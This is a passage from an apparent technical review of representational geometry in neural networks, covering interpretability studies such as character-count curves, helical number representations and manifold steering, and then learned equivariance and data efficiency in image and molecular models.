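| Rotation, uniform rescaling and shift | Also angles between directions, effective rank, estimates of intrinsic dimension and nearest neighbours |
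| Rotation and shift only | Also lengths, distances and the size of a steering vector |

An invertible linear map of the embeddings can change the height of the spike at period 10, but it leaves the number classes as separable as before. A linear probe gives the same answers once its weights are adjusted to match, and the largest ratio of between-class to within-class variance along any direction stays the same.

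The choice of measurement can have practical consequences. KeyDiff is a method that saves memory by deleting stored keys, which it chooses by their cosine similarity. Two versions of a model that compute the same function could therefore delete different keys. Yao and colleagues propose measuring the distance between keys $k_1$ and $k_2$ by

$$d(k_1,k_2)^2=\mathbb{E}\big[(q^{\top}(k_1-k_2))^2\big],$$

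where the average is over the queries $q$ that the model produces. This is the mean squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other, and rewriting the weights doesn't alter it.

One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about that network. Yao and colleagues accept this, but say researchers must show that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs before attributing it to anything more general. Their paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how much measurements of the geometry vary in practice.

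### Controls for a claim of group structure

A researcher who claims that a network represents the months as $\mathbb{Z}_{12}$ should specify where in the network the activations come from, how they measure distance, and whether the result holds in several training runs. If the shape appears only in queries or keys, they should use a quantity that does not change when the weights are rewritten in an equivalent form.

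Shuffling the month labels tests whether the calendar order could be due to chance, but it also destroys the smoothness that can produce a horseshoe. A better comparison is an open sequence of twelve items whose similarity falls with distance at the same rate. Unlike that sequence, a cycle should have December as close to January as other neighbouring months are to each other, and its components should come in pairs of roughly equal variance. Training a model on text with the same word frequencies but randomised months would test whether frequency alone produces the pattern.

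Showing that a representation has group structure requires a composition test. A map for "one month later" fitted on some contexts should work on others, and applying it repeatedly should reproduce shifts of several months. Showing that the model uses this structure also requires intervening on the activations.

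## Interventions that test whether the geometry drives behaviour

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed maximum line width. A language model processing such text has to predict a newline whenever the next word would not fit, although its input includes neither the width nor a count of the characters already on the line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, then tested their explanation by changing the model's activations.

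### A curve that counts characters

The researchers stripped the newlines from prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, the model predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the number of characters since the last newline with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but the representation of the count can still be curved. When the researchers averaged the activations after layer 2 for each count, the 150 averages traced a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95 per cent of the variation among them. On a straight axis of reasonable length, counts such as 41 and 42 would be too close together to tell apart. A curve that bends through several dimensions puts neighbouring counts further apart without making any activation very large.

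The curve also ripples. The cosine similarity between the vectors for two counts is positive when the counts are close, negative when they are further apart, and positive again at still greater distances. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this pattern by starting with vectors around a circle, each similar only to its close neighbours, and keeping only the few largest Fourier modes.

### Comparing the count with the line width

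At each newline, the model uses a similar curve to represent the width of the line that has just ended. Attention heads then compare the two curves by taking the dot product of a query and a key. In what Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, the query and key weights rotate the count curve relative to the width curve, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

A single circle shows why this helps. Suppose that count $i$ sits at $2i$ degrees and width $k$ at $2k$ degrees, and that the head turns every count forward by 10 degrees. The dot product is then

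$$\cos\big(2(k-i)-10\big)^\circ.$$

It peaks at 1 when five characters remain and is 0.64 when 30 remain, whether the line is 50 or 120 characters wide. If the count and the width were positions on a straight axis, the head could only multiply them, and the product would not peak near the end of the line.

A single head's output does not always identify how many characters remain. In this example, the score is the same for zero and ten, and in the real model, one boundary head has similar outputs for 5 and 17. The model combines several heads with different offsets, and their summed outputs trace a curve in two dimensions where each number of remaining characters has its own position.

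Late in the model, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. A boundary derived from average activations identified the correct newline positions with an AUC of 0.91, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

### Changing the count

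When the researchers removed the subspace representing the count from one early layer, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a newline. For comparison, they also removed random subspaces of the same dimension.

The researchers also changed the model's character count on one prompt. The last line had 42 characters and the line width was 50. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten characters including a space and a full stop, so it did not fit. Without intervention, the model predicted a newline with a probability of 0.79. The researchers then subtracted the average activation for a count of 42 in three early layers and added the average for another count. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Changing the later representation of the characters remaining on the line also changed its prediction.

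This is good evidence that position on the curve affects the decision. The researchers did not alter the rotation. The evidence for it comes from the heads' weights, which align the learned vectors for count and width as the explanation predicts.

They also tested the heads by changing the text. In files that record changes to code, the string "@@" can mark a new place to start counting. When they inserted it into the aluminum prompt, heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attended to "@@", which disrupted the newline prediction. They tested 180 two-character strings in the same positions, and most left a newline as the top prediction. The few that disrupted this prediction were mostly related to code, and strings that drew more attention away from the newline tended to have larger effects.

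Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers can't repeat these interventions on it. Gurnee and colleagues shared attribution graphs for two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B. These graphs trace how learned features influence one another and the output on one prompt. They report no count curve, boundary heads or interventions for either model. The skill is common, and they cite work by Michaud and colleagues that found it in a model with only 70 million parameters. Whether other models use the same geometry remains open.

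### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three language models on the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent.

The researchers propose that the activation at the token for a number $a$ is approximately a weighted sum of

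$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}\quad\text{and}\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100.$$

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalised helix. It has several circles sharing a straight axis, where an ordinary helix has only one.

A model could use this shape to add numbers by adding their angles on each circle. For 36 and 87, the angles on the circle with period 10 are 216 and 252 degrees. Their sum is 108 degrees beyond a full turn, the position of 3, which is the last digit of the answer. On the circle with period 100, the angles 129.6 and 313.2 degrees add up to 82.8 degrees beyond a full turn, the position of 23. The straight component can then distinguish 123 from 23. The period-100 circle alone would determine the last two digits, but its neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so the shorter periods make the last digit more reliable.

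To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran a sum with a different first number and replaced the activation at that number's token with the fitted helix for $a$. They measured how much this raised the logit of the answer for $a$. They compared the helix with the full activation for $a$, its first nine principal components and a polynomial with nine terms. The results for GPT-J, at the layer with the largest effect, were:

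| Task | Full activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a\times1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of $a$ after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix restored most of the effect of the full activation. It did better than the first nine principal components, although no other nine directions capture more variance. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not restore the effect, so the functions are not flexible enough to fit any arrangement. Removing the helix's dimensions damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation. The helix is therefore close to sufficient and necessary for addition. On three of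 the other tasks, it did worse than the principal components, which suggests that the models also represent numbers in ways the helix doesn't capture.

### Whether the model rotates the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add using the clock algorithm, which adds angles. In GPT-J, they describe the following steps:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token.
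2. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 turn these into a helix for $a+b$.
3. The feed-forward parts of layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits.

Patching supports this division of labour. Twenty of the 448 attention heads account for 84 per cent of the heads' combined effect. Eleven of them mainly carry the two inputs, five carry the answer, and four carry both. In layers 14 to 18, a helix in $a+b$ describes the feed-forward outputs increasingly well. These outputs mostly affect the answer through later layers. From layer 19 on, more of their effect goes directly to the logits.

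Individual neurons also fit this geometry. GPT-J could complete 80 per cent of the prompts using about 1 per cent of its neurons. When the researchers replaced these neurons' inputs with fitted sums of linear and periodic functions of $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, the model kept about three quarters of that performance.

The evidence is weakest for the second step, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the computation that produces the new helix. They suggest trigonometric identities only as a hypothesis. A model that represents numbers on helices could put the answer on one however it computed the sum, so an answer helix doesn't show which method the model used. The pizza algorithm or a large lookup table would also produce the right angle. Nikankin and colleagues had claimed that language models do arithmetic with many separate heuristics in particular neurons, and finding neurons that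 respond periodically to $a+b$ does not rule this out.

The evidence is weaker still for Llama 3.1 8B, where patching in the answer helix had less effect than in the other two models. The researchers suspect this is because its feed-forward design is different. The experiments therefore show that the models use position on the helix, but don't establish that they add by rotating it.

### Curves in activations and in outputs

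The experiments described so far changed an activation and looked at the model's preferred answer. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) examines the whole probability distribution over answers. For example, a model asked what day comes four days after Monday may give most of the probability to Friday and most of the rest to Thursday and Saturday. As the answer moves through the week, these distributions can trace their own loop.

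The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B and simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, such as two days after Monday and three days after Sunday, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same for the output distributions, using the Hellinger distance

$$d_H(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\lVert\sqrt p-\sqrt q\,\rVert,$$

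which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. They then correlated distances along the output curve with distances along the activation curve, and with straight-line distances between activations:

| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
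| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

As with the date curves of Modell and colleagues, distances along a curve give little information about how it bends. The high values mainly show that both curves put the answers in the same order with similar relative spacing. The comparison also disadvantages straight lines, because it compares straight-line distances between activations with distances along a curve between outputs. Straight-line distances between activations might agree better with straight-line distances between outputs.

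### Steering along the curve and across it

Wurgaft and colleagues then moved the activation from the average for one answer to the average for another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability shifted from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight paths, it jumped between answers that are not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated tokens became more likely than any single answer.

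To measure this, they took the Bhattacharyya distance from the model's output to the nearest point on the output curve at each of the 50 steps, then added up the distances. The Bhattacharyya distance is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they overlap less.

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
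| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight path strayed nearly three times as far on average. For weekdays, however, its average distance was only 0.019 per step, which corresponds to an overlap of about 98 per cent with some output on the curve. For ages it was 0.27, or an overlap of about 76 per cent. These averages include steps near the endpoints, where any path should give ordinary outputs, so the middle of the path may be much further from the curve.

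Two features of the design favour the curve. First, the curve passes exactly through the average activations for the answers in between, so a path along it from Monday to Thursday is almost certain to produce Tuesday and Wednesday on the way. Second, steering along the curve changed only 64 principal components of the prompt's activation, while straight steering replaced the whole activation. Some of the unnatural output from straight steering may therefore come from losing information about the prompt. A straight line within the same 64 components would have been a fairer comparison.

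The reverse test avoids some of these problems. The researchers chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce those outputs. The search started from a straight line, used 32 components and was not required to follow the activation curve, but the resulting paths still bent towards it. For weekdays, months and letters, the paths matched the curve with an $R^2$ of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. For ages, the values were 0.47 and 0.24.

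In tasks other than the weekday one, the search also penalised activations whose length differed from the lengths at the endpoints. This penalty could make the path bend, because a straight path between two points on a sphere passes closer to the centre than the points themselves. The weekday search didn't use the penalty and matched the curve about as well, so the penalty can't explain the whole result.

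### What a late layer can show

All of these language-model experiments changed activations at layer 28 of 32, at the token where the model is about to answer. The model has probably computed the answer by then, which is why Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer. Since little processing remains, we would expect activations that lead to similar outputs to lie close together. Averaging over questions with the same answer also removes any information about how the model combined the starting day with the number of days. We can therefore learn something from these experiments about how Llama converts an answer into probabilities, but little about how it calculates the answer.

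The calendar experiment by Engels and colleagues is more informative about how the model calculates, because it replaced the starting day in early layers, before the model had done any addition. The character-count experiment also intervened early, when the model still had to compare the altered count with the line width and the next word.

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested shapes that the model could only have learned from its prompt. They assigned arbitrary words to the points of a five-by-five grid and gave Llama a random walk of 2,048 words between neighbouring points. Distances along the surface fitted to the activations had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the surface fitted to the outputs, against 0.90 for straight-line distances. Moving activations along one direction of the surface changed the predicted row while leaving the column nearly the same, and moving them along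 the other direction did the opposite. A table of word co-occurrences from training can't explain this, because the words' positions on the grid were arbitrary.

Their last experiment used a small video model that predicts the next frame of Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must build up speed to leave a valley. Activations for the car's positions lay on a curve that nearly closes, because the model gives similar activations to the far left wall and the goal on the right. When the researchers shifted the activations along the curve from one position to another, the car in the decoded frames moved smoothly up the hill. When they shifted them in a straight line instead, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination.

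They report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation and output curves, and 0.06 for straight-line distances. But the researchers calculated the "output", a probability for each position, from how close an activation lies to points on the activation curve, so a strong match is largely built into the method. The decoded frames are better evidence, although they show only one pair of positions.

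### An estimate of a distribution

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for a quantity that the model has to estimate. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the distribution. The activations traced one curve when they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, and another when they varied the standard deviation and kept the mean fixed.

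They then tried to move the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500 by changing its last-layer activations. Moving in a straight line towards the average activation for 700 gave a distribution with the right mean but far too wide a spread. Moving along the curve kept the spread much closer to 100. The researchers show this in plots and give no summary statistics.

The curvature alone doesn't explain the widening. Only a normalisation step and a linear map separate these activations from the logits. Without the normalisation, the halfway activation would produce the average of the two sets of logits. For exact normal distributions with means of 300 and 700, that average is, up to a constant,

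$$-\frac{(x-300)^2+(x-700)^2}{4\cdot100^2}=-\frac{(x-500)^2}{2\cdot100^2}-2,$$

which describes a normal distribution with mean 500 and the correct standard deviation of 100. The widening must therefore come from the normalisation, or from ways in which the model's outputs are not exactly normal, perhaps far from the mean.

The model's predictions can also spread widely without steering. When the numbers in a prompt switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's estimate of the mean adjusted quickly, but the spread of its predictions widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. The model's representation therefore leaves the curve of constant spread as it moves between the two estimates. Steering along that curve is useful for changing the mean alone, but it does not reproduce how the model changes its estimate when it gets new evidence.

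### Position on a curve and movement by a group

If moving activations along a straight path disturbs a model's output, that is only weak evidence that the model uses a curve, because later layers may respond unpredictably to any activation unlike those they received in training. The substitutions are stronger evidence because they change the answer in a predictable direction. They show that position on the curve helps to determine where Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks a line and what sum GPT-J gives. Neither result requires the model to apply a group operation.

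The boundary heads come closest to one. In the circle example above, the score depends only on $k-i$, so adding the same number to the count and the width leaves it unchanged. For the real curve, Gurnee and colleagues describe a linear map in the head's weights that slides the curve along itself. Such a map exists for curves made from Fourier modes, though not for most rippled curves. Fourier modes explained at most 10 per cent less of the variance in the count curve than the same number of principal components, so the count curve is approximately of this kind, but not exactly, partly because the model represents larger counts less precisely.

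The count curve has two ends, like the curve of release dates, so the heads can at most apply shifts within its range. To test whether they do, one could move the representations of the count and the line width forward by ten characters and check whether the newline prediction stays the same. One could then check whether two shifts of five have the same effect as one shift of ten. None of the four studies reports such a test.

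## Learned symmetries in image networks and their effect on generalisation

A photograph of a cat still shows a cat if the camera moves slightly left or tilts a few degrees. In image recognition, researchers therefore know some symmetries in advance. They can build a symmetry into a network or let the network learn it from examples. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position, so shifting the image should shift the activations by the same amount. Vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate them through attention, have no such constraint. Ordinary networks of both kinds have to learn rotational symmetry from data.

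### Measuring sensitivity to small movements

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how fast a network's output changes as the image starts to move. Write $f$ for the network and $R_tx$ for the image $x$ rotated by an angle $t$. A classifier's output should not change at all, and its Lie derivative is

$$\mathcal{L}f(x)=\frac{d}{dt}\,f(R_tx)\Big|_{t=0}.$$

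If a rotation of 0.1 degrees raises the score for "cat" from 4.00 to 4.02, the derivative of that score is about 0.2 per degree. Some layers produce a grid of activations that should rotate with the image. For these, one rotates the output back before comparing:

$$\mathcal{L}f(x)=\frac{d}{dt}\,R_{-t}f(R_tx)\Big|_{t=0}.$$

Squaring the derivative and averaging over outputs and images gives the local equivariance error. If the derivative is zero for every possible image, the network also handles large rotations correctly, because a large rotation is a sequence of small ones. A low average on ordinary photographs does not guarantee this, because the small rotations soon produce tilted images that the measurement did not include.

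The chain rule divides the error among the layers, each of which contributes its own violation of the symmetry, amplified or reduced by the layers after it. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from layers that shrink the grid and from nonlinear functions such as ReLU. Gruver and colleagues attribute this to aliasing, in which a pattern too fine for the grid appears as a coarser one. On a grid of eight points, for example, a wave with seven cycles looks the same as a wave with one. If the image moves right, the apparent wave moves left. Transformers also contain nonlinear layers, and dividing the image into patches at the start adds another large error.

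### What the correlation with accuracy could mean

Gruver and colleagues measured equivariance error in 410 pretrained image classifiers. More accurate models had lower error for shifts, rotations and shears. Among models with the same accuracy, the researchers found no significant difference in error between convolutional networks and the more flexible designs.

The models also differed in size, training data and training method, any of which could improve both accuracy and equivariance. In separate comparisons, larger models, more data and better training methods all reduced the equivariance error, often by more than Blur-Pool did, an architectural change designed to prevent aliasing. One of these training methods relied on blending and splicing images, which has no obvious connection with shifts or rotations.

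Accuracy can also produce consistency directly. If a classifier labels 90 per cent of a set of images correctly, and 90 per cent of the shifted copies, it must give both versions the same label for at least 80 per cent of the images. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a classifier that answers "cat" to everything is perfectly invariant but mislabels every image that isn't a cat.

Examining the network's internal activations partly avoids this problem. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, compared the activations for transformed and untransformed images at each depth. Translation equivariance in the early and middle layers correlated somewhat with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and at the final output the correlation was almost perfect. For rotation, they found little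 correlation before the late pooling step, which averages over positions.

With only six models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The two models without convolutions had the least translation equivariance in the early and middle layers. If they were also among the less accurate models, the difference in architecture could account for much of the correlation.

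Bruintjes and colleagues then trained smaller networks to find out what increases equivariance. Training on random crops of the images raised it from the middle layers onwards. CutMix, the splicing method in the training recipe that Gruver and colleagues studied, slightly lowered it in the middle layers and did not raise it elsewhere. Wider networks had less translation equivariance in their intermediate layers but about the same invariance at the end. This is compatible with the finding that larger models have more equivariant outputs, because the two studies measured different parts of the network.

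Adding rotations to the task had surprisingly little effect on a convolutional network's rotation equivariance. The researchers trained the network on upright digits, on digits in four orientations, and on digits in four orientations with labels that included the orientation. Equivariance in the three cases differed only in the late layers.

Measurements from 2026 give a similarly mixed picture:

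- **Augmented training.** *SEIS* (2026) reports that training ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on shifted, rotated and rescaled images raised an equivariance score in its deeper layers from about 0.45 to 0.62. Invariance in the deepest layer rose from about 0.28 to 0.41.
- **Image encoders.** *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compared the features of original and rotated images. In every encoder tested, similarity fell as the angle grew. It fell most steeply in DINOv2 and less in SigLIP and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The comparison used cosine similarity, which Bruintjes and colleagues found to be sensitive to average activation, so the ranking is less reliable than the general decline.
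- **Robot control.** *EquiVLA* (2026) measured how far the actions of GR00T N1.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements, depart from rotation equivariance. The error was 7.75. It fell to 0.84 when the researchers made the part that chooses actions equivariant, and to 0.28 when they also corrected the visual features.

Large-scale training doesn't guarantee equivariance, and the equivariance a model does learn may not extend to unfamiliar data. Gruver and colleagues found that equivariance was weaker on test images than on training images, and weaker still on medical images. The gap was similar for convolutional networks and transformers.

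### Why a symmetry saves data

Suppose that the correct output for an image is 1 in all four quarter-turn orientations, and that a network gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean squared error is 0.21. Replacing each output with their average, 0.6, reduces the error to 0.16, and the difference of 0.05 is the variance of the four outputs. In general, if all orientations are equally common, the mean squared error is the error of the averaged output plus this variance. Averaging therefore lowers the error unless the network is already invariant. Elesedy and Zaidi proved in 2021 that equivariance gives linear and kernel models a strict advantage of this kind.

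Without the symmetry, a network needs data to remove the variance between orientations. With it, all the transformed versions of an input count as one point, which leaves fewer directions for the data to cover. According to Perera, Alves dos Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Gap*, Tahmasebi and Jegelka showed in 2023 that the error of a kernel method trained on $n$ examples is at most of order

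$$n^{-s/(s+d/2)},$$

where $s$ describes how smooth the correct function is and $d$ is the number of dimensions left after merging the transformed versions. With $s=1$, reducing $d$ from 2 to 1 changes the exponent from $-1/2$ to $-2/3$. Reducing the bound to a hundredth then takes 1,000 times as much data instead of 10,000.

Perera and colleagues derived a related law for diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. They measured the average squared distance from a real data point to the nearest point the model can generate. If the model fits its training objective perfectly, it can only reproduce its training points. An equivariant model can also produce every transformed version of them. For large $n$, the average squared distance is approximately

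$$\frac{J}{n^{2/d}},$$

where $J$ is a constant and $d$ is again the number of remaining dimensions.

The surface of a sphere has two dimensions. If a model is equivariant to rotation about one axis, only one dimension remains, the position along that axis. The average squared distance then scales as $1/n^2$ instead of $1/n$, so reducing it to a hundredth takes ten times as much data instead of 100 times. Experiments with small networks matched these slopes, even though the circles of latitude differ in length and the proof assumes they are equal.

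For photographs, the gain may be much smaller. Perera and colleagues estimate an intrinsic dimension of 18 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. By their law, halving the average squared distance would take 512 times as much data with 18 dimensions and about 360 times as much with 17. A finite group, such as the four quarter turns, doesn't reduce the dimension and can only lower $J$. The law also compares a model that has the exact symmetry with one that merely copies its training points. A network that had learned the symmetry approximately would fall between them.

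### When augmentation makes a network equivariant

The usual way to teach a network a known symmetry is data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training examples. Augmentation rarely makes a single network exactly equivariant, but the average of many networks trained this way can be.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves that the average over an ensemble of networks trained with data augmentation is equivariant. The argument is easiest to follow for mirror images. Reversing every filter in a network from left to right gives a twin that responds to any image as the original responds to that image's reflection. With standard random initialisation, the two networks are equally likely starting points, and they remain twins throughout training if the data contain the mirror image of every example. If one network scores left-facing cats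 higher than right-facing ones, its twin does the opposite by the same amount, so the differences cancel in the average.

The guarantee of equivariance covers the average over all possible initialisations, so a real ensemble of a few networks is only approximately equivariant. The guarantee holds throughout training and for any input, including inputs unlike the training data. It applies to finite groups and to continuous ones such as rotations, provided the architecture allows the twin of every network it contains. Architectures whose filters have a lopsided shape, for example, fail this condition for rotations. Gerken and Kessel proved an earlier version for infinitely wide networks.

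For a single network, the result is weaker. Nordenfors and Flinth (2025), in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, show that a network with exactly equivariant weights stays equivariant during idealised training on fully augmented data, but that small departures from equivariance can grow. They also prove that a sufficiently strong penalty on the non-equivariant part of the weights pulls the network back. In a test on handwritten digits rotated by quarter turns, a moderate penalty kept networks trained with augmentation close to equivariance, while networks trained without it drifted away. With a very weak penalty, the networks trained with augmentation drifted too.

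Averaging at test time can also replace built-in symmetry. In *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), a network trained with data augmentation never reached the target accuracy when it processed each test input once, while an equivariant network did. Averaging the augmented network's outputs over all transformed versions of each input made it match the equivariant network at every training-set size. This suggests that the equivariant network's advantage in this case came mostly from averaging. Test-time averaging requires one forward pass for each element of the group.

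*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports that augmentation over the whole symmetry group closed the gap in task performance for small models but never made them exactly equivariant.

### Digits that are never upright in training

All of these methods require researchers to know the symmetry and apply it to every kind of example. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, asked whether a network can transfer a symmetry from some classes to others. They rotated handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset to eight angles, 45 degrees apart. They then trained the network on every digit at all eight angles, except that they left out the upright images of one digit, such as 5.

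A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did well on new images of the kinds they were trained on, but much worse on upright images of the missing digit. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help. Adding more angles, which narrowed the gaps between them, gradually raised accuracy until the networks succeeded.

Gruver and colleagues found that a pretrained transformer, after further training on rotated digits, misclassified 1.14 per cent of test images, compared with 0.68 to 2.28 per cent for networks with built-in rotation equivariance. However, every digit in that benchmark appears at all angles in training, so a good score doesn't show that invariance learned on one digit carries over to others.

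To explain the failure, Perin and Deny used the theory of infinitely wide networks, which behave like kernel regression. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training examples. The similarity measure, called a kernel, depends on the architecture and stays fixed during training.

We take one image from each of two classes, rotate each to $N$ angles, and label the classes +1 and −1. We arrange the $2N$ images around a circle so that the classes alternate, and assume that similarity depends only on distance around the circle. The similarity matrix $K$ then has the same form as the matrix for the four seasons, so its eigenvectors are waves. Let $\lambda_k$ be the eigenvalue at frequency $k$. The labels alternate between +1 and −1, so they form the wave with the highest frequency, $N$.

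Now leave out one image and predict its label from the others. In kernel regression, the error at the missing point is its entry in $K^{-1}y$, where $y$ is the list of labels, divided by its diagonal entry in $K^{-1}$. Because $y$ is an eigenvector, $K^{-1}y=y/\lambda_N$. The diagonal entries of $K^{-1}$ all equal the average inverse eigenvalue, written $\langle\lambda^{-1}\rangle$. The size of the error is therefore

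$$\varepsilon=\frac{\lambda_N^{-1}}{\langle\lambda^{-1}\rangle}.$$

The predicted label has the right sign if $\varepsilon$ is below 1.

With two angles per class, there are four images. Suppose each has similarity 1 to itself, $b$ to both images of the other class, and $c$ to the other image of its own class. If the missing label is +1, three choices of $b$ and $c$ give:

| Similarity to the other class, $b$ | Similarity within the class, $c$ | Error $\varepsilon$ | Predicted label |
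|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.51 | −1.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

In the first row, the missing image looks more like the other class than like its own, and the prediction is badly wrong. Perin and Deny's example is an upside-down 4, which might look more like a 6 than like an upright 4. Moving the classes apart makes the prediction barely correct. Bringing the two images of the same class closer together, as smaller steps between angles would, makes it correct by a wider margin. The network succeeds when the missing image is close enough to others of its class, whether or not the network has learned anything about rotation.

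Real digits don't alternate evenly around a circle, so the researchers averaged the entries of the similarity matrix to give it the required form. The formula still tracked the exact kernel predictions for pairs of digits, and roughly matched the results of trained networks of ordinary width. For ten digits with 13 examples each, it also reproduced the gradual rise in accuracy as the number of angles grew.

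Building a symmetry into the network removes the problem. If a convolutional network averages its last layer over all positions, every shifted copy of an image has the same similarity to everything else, so the error for a missing shift is zero. A convolutional network with a fully connected last layer generalised poorly even to missing shifts. The averaging network also did unexpectedly well on missing rotations, where zero error is not guaranteed and the formula was less accurate. Perin and Deny suggest that the network recognises small details shared by rotated versions of a digit.

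Perin and Deny's theory assumes that the kernel stays fixed, whereas real networks can change their features during training. They acknowledge that networks with stronger feature learning might learn a symmetry in some cases. Ordinary training failed on the task in their experiments, but this does not show that it must fail on every task.

### Why networks can complete a group table

Small networks trained on part of a group's multiplication table learn to fill in the rest, sometimes after a long delay. Recognising an upright 5 is a similar test, because the image combines a familiar digit with a familiar angle.

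The most important difference is probably the input. A network that adds modulo 113 receives each number as a separate token. The token for 40 appears in many training pairs, so the network can learn where to place it on a circle and use the same position in new pairs. The image network receives only pixels, which don't mark the digit and the angle as separate, so it would first have to separate them. If it received one token for "5" and another for "upright", naming the digit would be trivial.

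The kind of output the task requires may also matter. To complete a group table, a network has to keep track of both elements, because changing either one changes the answer. A digit's label is the same at every angle, so the network can learn a separate set of shapes for each digit without representing the angle or how rotations combine.

A fixed kernel would also do badly on the table. Suppose that 40 + 70 is missing from the training data. Every training pair that shares one number with it in the same position, such as 40 + 71, has a different sum. For a method that relied on this similarity, these pairs would be evidence against the right answer. Networks succeed because training changes their embeddings until the numbers lie on circles. Learning features is therefore necessary for the table, but it may not be enough for rotated digits. Perin and Deny's ordinary networks could also change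 their features, and they still failed.

Training time is another possible factor. Nanda and colleagues' addition network needed about 10,000 passes through its training pairs before it generalised, while Perin and Deny report only that they trained for more than 1,000. One could test these explanations by giving an image network the angle as a separate token, or by asking it to output the angle as well as the digit. If it then recognised upright 5s, the problem would be how the task presents the symmetry rather than the network's ability to learn one.

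### Whether built-in symmetry still pays at scale

If a network can learn a symmetry from enough augmented data, building it in may not be worth the extra complexity. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules without the built-in equivariance of AlphaFold 2. The paper describes a wider move towards transformers trained with augmentation, which can perform about as well as equivariant networks while using simpler code and less computation. It also notes that these systems deal with a limited set of symmetries, including some that transformers learn efficiently.

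The best evidence that built-in symmetry helps comes from models that predict the forces between atoms. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025), error fell as a power law in computation, data and model size. The exponent was larger for models with more built-in equivariance, so their advantage should increase with scale. This contradicts the idea that built-in symmetry helps only when data are scarce.

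*Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) reports a similar result on QM9, a collection of small molecules. It compared two versions of one architecture, one with built-in equivariance and one trained with augmentation. The equivariant version improved faster as the training set grew, but with little data the augmented version was sometimes better. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, notes that other recent work suggests exact symmetry may limit performance as data increase, and calls for more systematic comparisons.

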